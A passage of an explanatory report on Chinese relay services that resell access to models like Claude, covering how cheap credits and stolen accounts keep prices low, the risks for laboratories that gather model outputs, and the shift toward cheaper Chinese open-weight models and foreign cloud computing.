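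The low prices come largely from free credits, shared subscriptions and stolen accounts, which developers and cloud companies can limit on their own. If Amazon stopped giving $100 in credits to every plausible new account, Poison Claude would have to raise its prices whatever country its owner lived in. Okta has not yet seen fraudsters use passkeys, logins tied to a person's device, in any of the mass sign-up campaigns it tracks. Limiting credits and requiring passkeys would not depend on an extradition treaty, though both would inconvenience honest new customers.

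Lower reliability may matter more than price to the buyers who most worry US officials. A student whose relay disappears loses a small balance, but a laboratory collecting millions of answers to train a model could lose its source halfway through, or find that the relay had been sending answers from a cheaper model. Laboratories can test for such substitution, and the largest have run their own accounts, so the harm is probably a delay and some extra expense.

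Customers who give up on relays can use Chinese models, many of which are open-weight, so anyone can download them and no foreign company can cut off access. In one week in early June 2026, Chinese models handled 14.2 trillion of the 36.1 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter, and their usage grew twice as fast as the total. This is weak evidence that relay customers are switching to Chinese models, because OpenRouter serves customers worldwide and the week ended before the security ministry's warning. But Chinese developers are trying to win these buyers. In October, 钛媒体's *倒卖Token暴利终结，AI中转站还剩几种活法？* (roughly, "The end of windfall profits from reselling tokens: how can relays survive?") reported that Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Zhipu and others were selling model subscriptions on shopping sites for the November sales.

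Chinese models were already much cheaper when the crackdown began. DeepSeek charges 6 yuan, about 85 cents, for a million output tokens from its V4-Pro model, against the $7.50 that reputable relays charge for Claude Opus 4.8. People who pay nearly nine times as much presumably think Claude is better for their work, so they would lose something by switching to a Chinese model. Their switching would also give Chinese developers more customers and data. But with fewer ordinary programmers using relays, a laboratory would have less traffic in which to hide its own requests.

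Computing power is harder to replace than a relay. The House Select Committee on the CCP argues that China cannot make enough advanced chips and depends on foreign cloud computing, but that gaps in policy and enforcement have kept Washington from making full use of this dependence. If Alibaba lost the capacity that its subsidiary Apex rents in Southeast Asia, it would need another supplier with tens of thousands of chips, buildings with enough power, and a willingness to risk its own supply from Nvidia. Replacing the relay that Guapi closed would cost 2,000 to 5,000 yuan, based on 中国新闻周刊's estimate of start-up costs.
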